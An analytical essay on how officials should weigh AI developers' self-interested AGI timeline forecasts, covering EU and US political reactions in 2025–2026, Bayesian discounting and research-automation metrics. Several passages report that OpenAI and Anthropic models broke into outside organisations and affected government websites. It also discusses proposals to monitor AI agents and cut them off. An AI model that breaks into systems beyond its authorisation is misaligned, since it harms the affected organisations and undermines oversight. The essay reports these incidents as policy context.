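A good record on short-range forecasts is better evidence than no record, but it is an imperfect guide to the accuracy of AGI forecasts. The successes of the past 18 months aren't independent. Mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rose because the same models improved quickly, so someone who always predicted rapid progress would have been right about all three, without having shown that they could predict a slowdown.

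The remaining obstacles to AGI may also be different in kind. Amodei told Patel that he was very confident about tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and said his small remaining doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. FrontierMath and programming tests measure almost none of this work. However, in mathematics, AI progressed from solving problems with known answers to having new insights much sooner than Todd had expected.

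People who agree about what the next models will be able to do can still disagree about the effects. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. Participants assumed that models had achieved particular test results, then estimated how likely AI was to rapidly accelerate its own development and transform society. Some people think automated research would have dramatic economic effects, while others think other bottlenecks would prevent them. A developer could therefore predict every test result correctly and still be wrong about the economic impact.

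An older tournament shows that short-range accuracy can do little to settle long-range disagreements. In 2022, 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, forecast the risks to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The experts thought a catastrophe this century was much more likely than the superforecasters did. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored both groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their records gave no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts. Although the groups disagreed mostly about risk, the same problem arises when forecasters disagree about AGI timelines.

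Correcting for a stable bias in developers' short-range forecasts would still leave a wide range of dates for AGI. If Todd's finding also applied to longer forecasts, events would take one to three times as long as developers predicted. Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 would then mean two to nine years, or between 2028 and 2035. Nobody has tested the finding on forecasts that long, because company leaders have only recently begun to give dates for AGI that are close enough to check.

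## How officials received the forecasts

Officials seldom compared the forecasts they heard with the developers' track record. Some repeated forecasts without having anyone examine them, and others dismissed forecasts because of who made them. By December 2026, enough had happened to judge several of these decisions.

### A sentence in a budget speech

At the EU's annual budget conference on 20 May 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

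The remark was a small part of von der Leyen's argument that the next EU budget should leave more room for surprises, and she mentioned AI alongside floods and heatwaves. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she explained that the EU fixes 90% of its spending years in advance and keeps less than 4% flexible. Her argument depended only on the fact that forecasts about AI can move by decades between one budget and the next, so it would have worked as well without the date.

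The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what the statement was based on. The Commission replied about three months later, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). It cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four people: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who won the Turing Award.

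On 10 November the ICCL published an open letter in which 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 people had signed within a week. The signatories called her claim unscientific and inaccurate and traced it to Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose statements they described as marketing. In that passage, which peberanek reproduces in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they didn't mention Bengio, the only person on the Commission's list who wasn't running a company that profits from AI.

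The sourcing was poor, even with Bengio included. Three of the four people named had money at stake, and nothing in the Commission's answer suggests that anyone had allowed for this. Amodei had written that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Von der Leyen left out that uncertainty when she told her audience that "we expect" something similar in 2026. Anthropic had made almost the same mistake on its own website two months earlier.

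The Commission had a better source in the first *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chaired and which was published in January 2025. About 100 experts wrote it, including an EU nominee. They disagreed about the pace of progress and concluded that it might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. That range would have supported von der Leyen's argument for a flexible budget better than a single year did.

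The ICCL also noticed that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT, and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. A spokesperson replied that staff use AI in their daily work "but there is always human oversight", according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The link suggests that officials may have looked for some of their sources only after the ICCL asked for them. If so, the list shows how the Commission defended the sentence but may not show where it came from.

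Whether the claim was wrong depends on the word "approach". MLex reported that von der Leyen predicted AI "would reach human-level reasoning", a stronger claim than she made. The Commission's spokesperson denied predicting human-level AI for 2026 and said that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson was retreating to a claim that was easier to defend, although it was compatible with her words.

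In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that people had failed to prove for decades. They still couldn't work dependably alone for weeks or match leading scientists in most disciplines, so AGI had not clearly arrived. But AI had clearly approached human reasoning, and in mathematics it was well ahead of nearly everyone. The older estimate for AGI, 2050, was much further out. In September 2025 Bengio had already told the EU's financial-risk board, in *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), that reasoning had made "outstanding progress over past year", despite remaining incoherences, and that planning was weaker.

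The signatories were therefore right to criticise the Commission's sourcing, but mostly wrong about its claim that AI would soon approach human reasoning. They had complained that the executives' statements lacked "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no forecast comes with a formal proof, including a forecast that AI will not approach human reasoning soon. The outcome does not show that the Commission's method was sound, either. If its staff had relied in the same way on Elon Musk instead of Amodei, they would have predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025.

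Two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that such statements cost money. They point to the AI Continent plan, in which the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They connect this thinking to the EU's aim of tripling its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, when data centres already use 22% of Ireland's electricity. The forecast does appear in a policy document as well as a speech. It's less clear that it caused the policy, because a government that expected only ordinary growth in AI use could also want more data centres.

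The Commission has staff who could check such a claim. In 2026 its AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in a safety unit where most have technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. The office was smaller but already existed when von der Leyen gave her speech.

### Two administrations, two verdicts

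In March 2025, six weeks after leaving office as President Biden's special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he expected extraordinarily capable AI systems within a few years, quite likely during Donald Trump's second term. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit these systems. According to the summary in Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, he said the government was actively preparing for systems that could do virtually any cognitive task a person can.

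Biden officials took the forecasts seriously. They restricted exports of advanced chips to China and set up an institute to test new models. In late 2024, the institute tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. These tests gave officials some evidence of their own about what existing models could do, though they couldn't establish when AGI would arrive.

Buchanan also explained why officials knew less about AI than about earlier technologies of similar importance. The Defense Department had funded much of the early work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet, but private companies had paid for modern AI. A general in 1960 could ask the government's own engineers when a new missile would be ready, but officials in 2024 had to rely mainly on the companies that sold AI for estimates of when AGI would arrive.

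Klein said that he had been hearing the same message from people in AI laboratories and people in government. If the officials had formed their view by talking to the laboratories, the two groups were not independent sources. The groups also overlapped. Tarun Chhabra, who testified for Anthropic in December 2025 that powerful AI would arrive under Trump, had worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council. Buchanan had no shares to sell while he was advising the president, which removes one reason to doubt his forecast but doesn't make it independent of the companies' forecasts.

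His forecast still has two years to run. It looks better supported in December 2026 than when he made it, because forecasters outside the companies have moved towards it. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Trump's advisers reached the opposite conclusion five months after Buchanan's interview. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. David Sacks, then Trump's AI "czar", wrote on X that "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted a rapid take-off in which one company's model improved itself and left the others behind, whereas the leading models were performing at similar levels. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven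 wrong".

Sacks had at least offered evidence, and part of his observation has held up, since no company has left all its competitors behind. But the evidence couldn't support his conclusion about timing. *AI 2027*, the best-known take-off scenario, placed the take-off in 2027, so believers and sceptics alike expected not to see one by August 2025. A disappointing release was a reason to push forecasts back somewhat. By the scenario's own later grading, progress in 2025 had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace, which is not nearly slow enough to show that AGI was not coming. Krishnan's claim of "proven" has held up worst. Within 14 months, AI was solving most of the problems on FrontierMath, where it had recently failed three-quarters of them.

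Sacks and Krishnan, the advisers, had interests too. Their administration had just decided to let Nvidia resume selling H20 chips to China, and it opposed state regulation of AI. Both policies are easier to defend if AGI is far away. This doesn't show that either adviser misstated what he believed, any more than OpenAI's need for money shows that Altman did. But an official who discounted Altman's forecast because of OpenAI's interests should also have discounted the advisers' dismissals because of theirs.

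### Congress before the alarm

Members of Congress had heard about AGI for years but had few ways to check what they heard. In September 2024, several former insiders testified to a Senate subcommittee. One of them, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, said the "biggest disconnect" between people inside AI companies and the public was over AGI. According to a TIME essay about the hearing, Washington mostly dismissed AGI as hype, and Senator Josh Hawley valued these witnesses because they had no vested interest in the companies.

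Hawley's instinct was sensible with regard to financial incentives. Former insiders can also confirm what a company is trying to build, which was Toner's main point. They are a weaker check on the company's AGI timeline, because the selection effect applies to them too.

The disbelief continued into 2025. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* quotes an unnamed AI policy adviser's impression that, as of June, Congress generally didn't believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. This is one person's view, on a website promoting a book that argues for halting such work. But it fits with an Axios report from the same month that companies were voluntarily sharing information about their models' capabilities with a few people in government but not with Congress. Senators had no private test results to check Altman's forecast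 against, whether or not they believed it.

### The objections of autumn 2026

Discussion moved away from the forecasts in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes executives arriving in Washington with competing blueprints for superintelligence. At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case they were needed. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and his main competitors agreed.

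Many Republicans were suspicious of the forecasts, for different reasons. A valid criticism of a company's motives may have no bearing on whether its forecast is accurate.

| Who | Objection | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Troy Downing | There is a "false sense of urgency" | Dates, at least by implication |
| Representative Ralph Norman | The subject is "too complex" to legislate on before the end of the year | Dates, by implication |
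| President Trump | The threat to humanity is "a HOAX" | Danger |
| Senators Ted Cruz and Rick Scott, Representative Brad Knott | Companies want rules that keep competitors out | Motive |
| Senator Ted Budd | Companies may be creating demand for their own security products | Motive |
| Downing, David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Worried companies can slow down by themselves | Motive for Downing, responsibility for Bessent |
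| Senator Bernie Moreno | Anthropic is selling shares while warning of extinction | Motive and consistency |

Hardly any officials argued about dates, and none in the table offered a later date for AGI or a reason to expect one. Downing came closest when he said that "the hyperbole is misplaced right now". He once worked as a research scientist at New York University's mathematics institute, so he was better placed than most of his colleagues to give technical grounds, but Prior (2026) doesn't quote him giving any in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts*.

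Norman's objection depends on a forecast as much as a call for haste does, but he didn't state one. When a reporter asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, he answered, "You've got to understand it." The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, similarly said he would recall the House to vote "if we had the solution". Both positions are reasonable if there is time to learn. But if powerful AI is a year or two away, Congress may have to choose between a law it only partly understands and no law at all.

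Trump objected to warnings about AI's dangers. On 13 September he blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). The next day he attacked the executives who were calling for regulation, in a post alleging "a sick conspiracy" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

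He gave no testable argument, and part of what he dismissed had already happened, since the companies themselves had reported the break-ins. Those incidents don't establish that AI threatens humanity, but they do make "hoax" the wrong word, because a hoax requires the people spreading the warning to know that it's false, and the companies' private records contain little evidence that they knew this.

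On the same day as his remark about negative forces, Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins," and by early October he had ordered federal agencies to call the technology "super intelligence". The name isn't a forecast, but it's an odd choice for an administration whose advisers had declared imminent AGI disproved a year earlier. By October, the White House and the laboratories agreed that AI was enormously powerful but disagreed about whether that was frightening.

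Representative Jay Obernolte, who chairs the House task force on AI, read Trump's post as an attack on excessive regulation and not on all oversight. He wanted Congress to act soon. "We've had some warning shots lately," he told reporters, and he feared a "Chernobyl moment". His case for regulating existing agents didn't depend on trusting anyone's AGI forecast. The incidents had already occurred, disclosing them had embarrassed the companies, and investigators could examine what the models had done. Two other members, the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, proposed standards for identifying AI agents on a network, monitoring them and cutting them off, which also requires no view about AGI.

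### Why frightened companies might not stop

In his best-known argument, Downing said that "any one of those people crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". Sacks had already told the companies to slow themselves down, and Speaker Johnson repeated the point. When Axios asked Bessent in October about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

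The premise is true, since no law obliges Anthropic or OpenAI to train a more powerful model, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still lose by stopping alone.

Suppose four companies are racing, and each believes there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cost it 100. The chance falls only to 9% if one company stops, but to 2% if all four do. Stopping costs a company 5 in lost business. These numbers are invented.

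- A company that stops alone pays 5 to reduce its expected loss by 1.
- If a rule stops all four, each pays 5 to reduce its expected loss by 8.

A sincere company would refuse to stop alone and would ask for the rule, so sincerity would be enough to explain what Downing saw in September. Economists call this situation a collective-action problem, the usual explanation for why fishing fleets worried about fish stocks keep fishing until somebody sets a quota.

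The employees' statement in July had made a similar request, asking for tools that would make a slowdown possible but not for the slowdown itself. Fortune (2026) reports that its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Executives may have wanted such tools for commercial reasons. That is harder to believe of the more than a thousand employees at competing companies who signed, although many of them own shares.

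AI companies can't easily slow themselves down. Slowing down alone is costly and achieves little, while a private agreement to slow down together might break competition law. Customers have already sued over an alleged agreement.

Bessent applied the same reasoning to countries. In the same interview he said that the United States must not lose its lead to China, and Budd told a reporter that there was no need to slow down "because China's not slowing down". If America is right not to stop while China continues, Anthropic's refusal to stop while OpenAI continues can't by itself show that Anthropic is insincere. Whatever Bessent thought of the people warning about AI, he evidently took some of the danger seriously. He said that the United States would propose a system for the two countries to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and he had already discussed rogue AI agents with China's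 vice-premier, He Lifeng.

The collective-action reply works only if a company would achieve little by stopping alone. In the example, a company whose own withdrawal would cut the risk by six points ought to stop whatever the others do. The reply is weakest for the company with the most capable model, which is the most likely to be in that position because its model may be the most dangerous. The reply also doesn't excuse a worried company from steps it can take while staying in the race, such as admitting outside testers or reporting incidents quickly. Downing's case would have been stronger if he had asked which of these steps each company had taken.

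Rick Scott, a former governor of Florida, made a similar point more bluntly when he said that nobody with a family should be building something that will kill that family. His argument fails to show that the executives don't believe their warnings, for the same reason as Downing's, but it's more serious as a moral objection. Someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone, and builds it because others will build it anyway, owes the public a better justification than that stopping would be expensive.

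### Rent-seeking

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the companies of rent-seeking, or using government to gain money or protection they hadn't earned in the market. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), he paraphrased their message as a request to "lock us into market dominance". Scott said companies had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and "that means I don't want any competition".

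Scott's experience is relevant because established companies do use rules against smaller competitors. It is a reason for legislators to be careful about which rules they pass, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. A builder who lobbies for strict fire codes may want to ruin smaller builders, but the houses may still be at risk of fire. Cruz could have addressed his own concern by writing rules that exempt small developers, as several state bills have done.

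The charge also overlooks the companies' disagreement with each other. OpenAI backed the bipartisan talks in Cruz's own committee, while Anthropic distrusted them, so the two companies can't both have been asking him to put the government in charge of everything. If rent-seeking explains OpenAI's position, Cruz should have looked for it in the committee's bill.

Budd theorized that the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products". This would explain warnings about hackers better than it would explain a call to slow development of the companies' most valuable models. Budd then recommended that engineers concentrate on safety, which suggests he did not think the danger was only a sales pitch.

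Some supporters of regulation also distrusted the executives. Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman, said that "you cannot trust billionaires to make decisions to keep us safe", and concluded that the government should have more control. Cruz had much the same distrust but wanted the government to stay out. Each position also depended on a further belief, Khanna's that AI is dangerous and Cruz's that the proposed rules would do more harm than good.

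### Moreno's letter

On 5 October Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's planned share sale. According to *‘Panic-inducing’* (Stan, 2026), Moreno said he didn't understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He noted that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue, and that Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%.

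The two messages are financially compatible. If AI kills everyone, an investor's shares become worthless, but so does the money the investor would otherwise have kept in the bank. The decision to buy therefore depends almost entirely on what happens if people survive. But a lesser disaster could bankrupt Anthropic and leave its shareholders alive and poorer. "Really, really badly" presumably includes some disasters of that kind, which give investors a good reason to pay less for shares and Anthropic a reason to disclose the risk. Securities law requires this disclosure to stop companies from hiding risks to reassure investors.

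There is a moral tension in Anthropic raising money to build AI faster while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the industry is going too fast. Amodei has long answered that AI will be safer if developers who worry about it are among the leaders. That answer is coherent, but it also justifies everything a purely commercial company would want to do, so a senator has good reason to press him on it.

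Moreno complained that Amodei's "panic-inducing commentary" neglected what AI could do for national security, and he wanted a more positive message. He didn't ask for the evidence behind the 25% figure or for Anthropic's internal forecasts. If Amodei had changed his message as Moreno wanted, officials would have heard a more reassuring account but learned nothing new.

For *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) interviewed lawmakers and White House advisers who also wanted AI executives to stop talking about catastrophe and build their products safely. Senator John Curtis of Utah said he could hardly imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans". Lawmakers complained that executives alternated between promising prosperity and predicting doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Executives who learn that warnings annoy the government have a new reason to give fewer of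 them, even to officials who want to hear them.

Administration officials had a better-founded complaint about Anthropic. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September but didn't mention that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account shortly afterwards, on a Friday evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews.

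Officials could consistently tell a company to stop frightening people and also blame it for keeping quiet, because they were objecting to different things. The company knows about an incident on a government website and the government can verify it, but a 25% chance of disaster is a judgement that nobody can verify. The delay in reporting is also relevant to the forecasts, because a company that is slow to report what has already happened may be selective in reporting what it expects to happen.

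### Believing and disbelieving without checking

Two mistakes recur in these cases. Von der Leyen adopted a forecast that nobody appears to have checked. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, may have done something similar in September 2026, when he said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Scott, Downing (in his remark about "something else going on") and the scientists who wrote to von der Leyen made the opposite mistake of treating the companies' interests as enough to settle whether the companies were right.

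Both mistakes come from judging the speaker instead of the evidence, so the same official can make both. An official may accept Huang's view of AI's promise because he runs the world's leading chip company, and reject Amodei's view of its dangers because he runs an AI company, without examining either view.

On the questions outsiders can now check, rejecting the forecasts in 2025 was a more misleading mistake than accepting them, although it had seemed more prudent at the time. Benjamin Todd's comparison found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic and the public much too pessimistic. That result covers only one period of unusually fast progress. Officials who believed every confident forecast about self-driving cars in 2016 would have found that accepting forecasts was the more misleading mistake.

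In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, and soon afterwards he was speaking of the threat from "superintelligent" AI. His response at that point seemed similar to von der Leyen's two years later. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, cites the episode as an example of Silicon Valley's ideas entering high politics, and argues that most of AI's risks are more evolutionary than revolutionary.

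In October 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one in which AI disappoints, and he announced an institute to test advanced models. He told an audience in London that AI companies shouldn't be left "marking their own homework", and that people need not lose sleep over superintelligence for now. He had taken the executives' forecasts seriously enough to spend public money on checking them.

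That decision has held up well. It didn't depend on AGI arriving by a certain date, so a missed date couldn't discredit it, and the institute's work on hacking and biological weapons would have been useful even if progress had stalled. The work hasn't shown British ministers when AGI will arrive. A test can show that a model is better at a task than the last one, but someone still has to judge how long the trend will continue.

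Some members of Congress were asking for similar powers by September 2026. Basu reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee on AI that could subpoena witnesses and documents, and that Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. The committee could subpoena a company's internal forecasts, which would show whether its executives believe what they tell Congress. A review of unreleased models could show whether the private results behind those forecasts exist.

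## How an official can discount a self-interested forecast

A subpoena could show what an executive really expects, but an official usually has to act on a forecast long before any documents arrive. The official can still discount the forecast, which means giving it less weight because of its source's interests without assuming it is false.

### How far a forecast should move an official

The weight a statement deserves depends on how much likelier the speaker would be to make it if it were true than if it were false. An executive who would say "AGI is near" whatever the evidence showed gives an official no information by saying it. This is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

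new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose an official puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A developer that is raising money then says AGI is near. The official judges that such a developer would say so 95% of the time if AGI were that close and 70% of the time if it weren't. The official therefore multiplies the odds by 95/70, or about 1.36, which raises them to 0.34 and the probability to about 25%. These rates are invented, but the method is the same for any others.

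If two more developers make the same forecast and all three reached it independently, the official multiplies the odds by 1.36 three times and arrives at about 38%. If the other two are only repeating the first, the estimate stays at 25%. In practice it falls between these figures, probably nearer 25%, because developers watch the same benchmarks and hire one another's staff. The European Commission overlooked this overlap when it named three chief executives in support of von der Leyen's date.

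Suppose the speaker would lose by saying that AGI is near, as a chip seller might when asking officials for looser export controls. The official judges that such a speaker would say AGI is near 60% of the time if that were true and only 10% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 6, so the official's probability that AGI is near rises from 20% to 60%, a much larger increase than the three eager speakers produced.

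| Says "near" when it is true | Says "near" when it is false | Official's probability after hearing "near" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 95% | 70% | 25% |
| 95% | 50% | 32% |
| 95% | 30% | 44% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% |
| 60% | 5% | 75% |

The false-alarm rate, in the middle column, matters most. An official who can't decide whether an eager developer's rate is 50% or 70% ends up with an estimate between 25% and 32%, which is a tolerable range. But for a reluctant speaker, a rate of 5% gives an estimate of 75% and a rate of 30% gives 33%, so it is worth finding out how reluctant the speaker is.

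As in the cheap-talk model, a developer eager to say AGI is near is most informative when it says AGI is far. If the first developer said "far" in the remaining 5% of cases when AGI is near and 30% when it is far, hearing "far" would lower the official's estimate of the probability that AGI is near from 20% to about 4%.

Lying, motivated belief and the selection effect all raise the rate of false alarms, so the official can apply the rule without knowing which one is responsible. The same rule applies to people who gain from a distant forecast. A White House adviser defending chip exports would often say AGI is far off even if it were near, so that statement should change the official's estimate only slightly.

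### Borrowing a discount from public works

Governments have dealt with self-interested forecasts for decades, because people who propose railways and bridges gain from making them look cheap and quick to build. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, distinguishes optimism bias, which is a sincere misjudgement, from strategic misrepresentation, which is a deliberate misstatement that helps to win approval. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), he and two colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, final costs averaged 28% above the estimates, and estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. The researchers argued that deliberate misstatement was the better explanation, because honest forecasters would err in both directions and learn from their mistakes. Other researchers reply that many overruns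 come from design changes made after approval.

AI developers' missed forecasts have also all been too early. But there are only a handful, covering a few years, and that record is too short to show that developers have failed to learn.

The UK Treasury's remedy works for both of Flyvbjerg's causes. It tells departments to add a percentage to a project's estimated cost and duration. Under its guidance, departments developing new equipment start by adding 200% to capital cost and 54% to duration, and may reduce both towards 10% as they show that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. Consultants derived these figures from 50 large British projects. Adding 54% to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years from October 2026 would put AGI between late 2029 and mid-2031.

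That calculation is only a rough guide, because engineers mostly knew how to build what those 50 projects promised. Adding a percentage to a date doesn't account for the chance that AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet. It would also be wrong to add 54% to the forecasts of outsiders, who have recently expected too little progress. The Treasury's procedure applies to AGI better than its numbers do. Under that procedure, an official starts with the full discount and reduces it only when the forecaster supplies evidence.

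### Fixing a definition and a date

An official can first ask a developer what it is forecasting and by when. Microsoft and OpenAI spent almost seven years on that question with their own money at stake, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019, when OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies". A court would have found OpenAI's usual definition of AGI hard to apply.

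In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a more measurable definition, under which AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is precise, but it measures profitability when it should measure capability. It could include a very profitable advertising system and exclude a machine that outthought every scientist but cost too much to run.

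In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI had a motive to declare AGI early because Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until then, so the change took the final decision away from the company that would benefit. Under the contract, Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

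The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to its models and products through 2032. OpenAI will keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause. The two companies, which have excellent lawyers and unusually good information about the technology, replaced AGI with fixed dates in their agreement.

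An official can ask a developer to forecast a narrower event than AGI. For example, the official could ask whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will complete 80% of a set of research tasks without human help. Each task would take a skilled person two weeks, and an outside body would choose the set. A developer that answers this question can't later meet its forecast by changing what AGI means.

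### Getting a probability, and keeping it apart from the request

The official can then ask for numbers, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% dates that Legg gave. If an executive refuses, the official can treat "could" as a claim that early AGI is possible, which few people dispute, and leave their own estimate roughly unchanged.

An official can also ask for a forecast when the developer isn't seeking anything from the government. A department could collect forecasts from every developer on the same day each year, before it announces which permits, subsidies or rules it is considering. When a developer does request something, the official can ask whether it would still make the request if AGI were twenty years away. OpenAI's October 2025 request for 100 gigawatts of new energy capacity a year passes this test, because the company argued for it without forecasting AGI. The official can then judge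 the request on jobs and electricity prices, without relying on a timeline.

Intelligence services separate the speaker from the claim in a similar way. British naval intelligence devised a grading system in the Second World War that NATO countries still use. An analyst grades the source from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability unknown), and the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). An AGI date would get a 6 whoever gave it. A developer's account of its current research might get a 2 (probably true) once an outsider had checked it. Separate grades make it harder for an official to accept a claim because they admire the speaker, or to reject one because they distrust the speaker.

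### Other audiences and statements against interest

An official can compare a developer's forecast with what the developer has told investors, staff and outside evaluators. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version, provides a small example. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

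METR read both the public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low but thought the company's models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between the two versions is slight, and the private one is uncertain in both directions. But the public wording made progress sound slower than the private wording did, and a company has an obvious reason to describe itself as just short of a threshold.

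Statements against the speaker's interest deserve the most weight, provided the official has worked out what the speaker wants from this audience. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Rules would cost OpenAI money, so his statement carries more weight than a sales pitch. But it also presents OpenAI's technology as extraordinarily powerful, so it isn't purely against the company's interest. It is also more about the danger of fast progress than about when AGI will arrive.

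Details that are awkward for a developer can be more useful to an official than dramatic appeals. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) discloses that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This would disappoint an investor who wants AGI soon but reassure a regulator, so the regulator should give the disclosure less credit for candour than the investor should.

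The same document shows how to test whether a company's apparent sacrifice was real. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power going to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in the following week. Researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. An official who hears that a company has slowed one project should ask what happened to the total across all projects. OpenAI says an earlier shutdown, in July, did sharply reduce its total reinforcement learning.

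### Measurements in place of dates

Nobody can check a claim about 2028 yet, but an outsider could check what share of AI research is done by AI today. Many short timelines depend on that share rising. If it kept rising, the end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human help.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on this in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. By the first measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter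 of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from July's internal records, messages and documents and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Anthropic relied on its own product to measure its use of that product. If outside researchers re-rated a random 500 of the tasks, they could estimate the share to within about four percentage points.

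OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research agents were running 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An agent that runs all night and fails still adds to the total.

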